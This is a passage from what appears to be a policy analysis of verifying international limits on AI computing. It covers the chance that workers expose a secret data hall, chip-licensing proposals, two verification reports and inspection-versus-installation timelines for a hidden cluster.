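A secret hall needs surveyors, miners, electricians and guards, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see in confidence what their employer has declared, and having them meet inspectors regularly in person. Rewards and anonymous reporting could encourage them to come forward.

The number of people matters a great deal. If each of n people has an independent chance p of reporting the site in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

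1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 200 workers has an illustrative half-percent chance of revealing the project, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. With 20 workers, it is about 10 percent. An excavation is therefore much harder to keep secret than a warehouse of chips, which a handful of people could look after. The formula probably overstates the chance of exposure in both cases, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them, and fear of punishment would affect them all at once. Baker and colleagues add that AI may reduce the number of people such a project needs.

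### Two views of hidden computing

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify that nobody has a large hidden cluster, but that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. They treat even inspections of suspect sites as only a supplement, because a careful state could evade them. But evasion may create new clues. A state that hid a data center from satellites by putting it under water might have to hire one of the few companies with the right experience, and someone there could report it.

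Their most ambitious idea would remove the need to find the chips. A chip could be built to run at full speed only if it regularly received a digital licence, so a secret stockpile would be of little use. This is the only proposal here that would deal directly with boxed chips. It depends on chips that their owner can't tamper with, which nobody has yet shown to be possible at this scale. Replacing 4 million older chips could cost $120 billion. Each government would also have to worry that a rival might use the licences to shut down its economy.

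Harack, Trager and colleagues are more confident in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They find that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

The two reports differ more about timing than about what is needed. The Oxford scheme also requires new monitoring hardware in data centers and a shared data center that both sides have checked. Harack and colleagues treat this mainly as a matter of investment, while Baker and colleagues stress unsolved research problems. The reports are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage worked on both. For preparations, the more cautious view seems safer, since monitoring hardware covers only working chips.

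### What a short-notice visit would find

If a clue does point to an undeclared site, a team arriving with 24 hours' notice, as under complementary access, would still find any underground hall there. In that time the owner could remove plans and labels, but not the excavation, the transformers or most of the cooling pipes.

Chips, by contrast, could be moved before inspectors arrive. At a warehouse with five loading bays, each filling a truck in an hour, workers could remove all 48 truckloads in about ten hours. Two hours' notice would leave most of the stock in place, but the IAEA can give such short notice only when its inspectors are already on a site. The inspectors could also ask the state to keep every truck inside from the moment of notice, and use satellite images to check that it complied. Trucks could still leave unseen between images, so an empty warehouse would prove very little.

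### Racing a three-month installation

The visit also has to happen soon enough for a rival to respond. The hypothetical state from the beginning has a hall, power, cooling and a stock of chips, and needs 90 days to install the chips. That is plausible, since Epoch assumes that about a quarter of a year passes between a chip's sale and its use. The table assumes that a rival needs 60 days to decide what to do and act. It also assumes that the rival notices after 14 days if it spots the deliveries, or after 45 if it spots only the cooling equipment starting up. The access times come from the cases described earlier.

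| Case | Days to notice | Days to get inside | Days to respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early clue, slowest lawful entry under the chemical treaty | 14 | 5 | 60 | 79 |
| Early clue, longest wait under the Iran deal | 14 | 24 | 60 | 98 |
| Late clue, slowest lawful entry under the chemical treaty | 45 | 5 | 60 | 110 |
| Early clue, a refusal as long as Iran's in 2020 | 14 | 210 | 60 | 284 |

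Only the top row meets the 90-day deadline, with 11 days to spare. If the state could install its chips in 30 days, the rival would have to respond within 11 days of getting inside, even with an early clue and the faster access.

The same delays are tolerable when the state has prepared less. In the earlier example, a state with a hall, power and cooling but no chips took 12 months to break out, so even the seven-month refusal would leave the rival almost three months to spare.

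A rival could save time by treating a refusal as proof of a violation and responding at once. In the bottom row, its response would then start after about 19 days instead of 224. But a government can have other reasons to keep inspectors out, as Iraq did. If the response is sabotage or a missile strike, misreading a refusal could start the conflict the agreement was meant to prevent.
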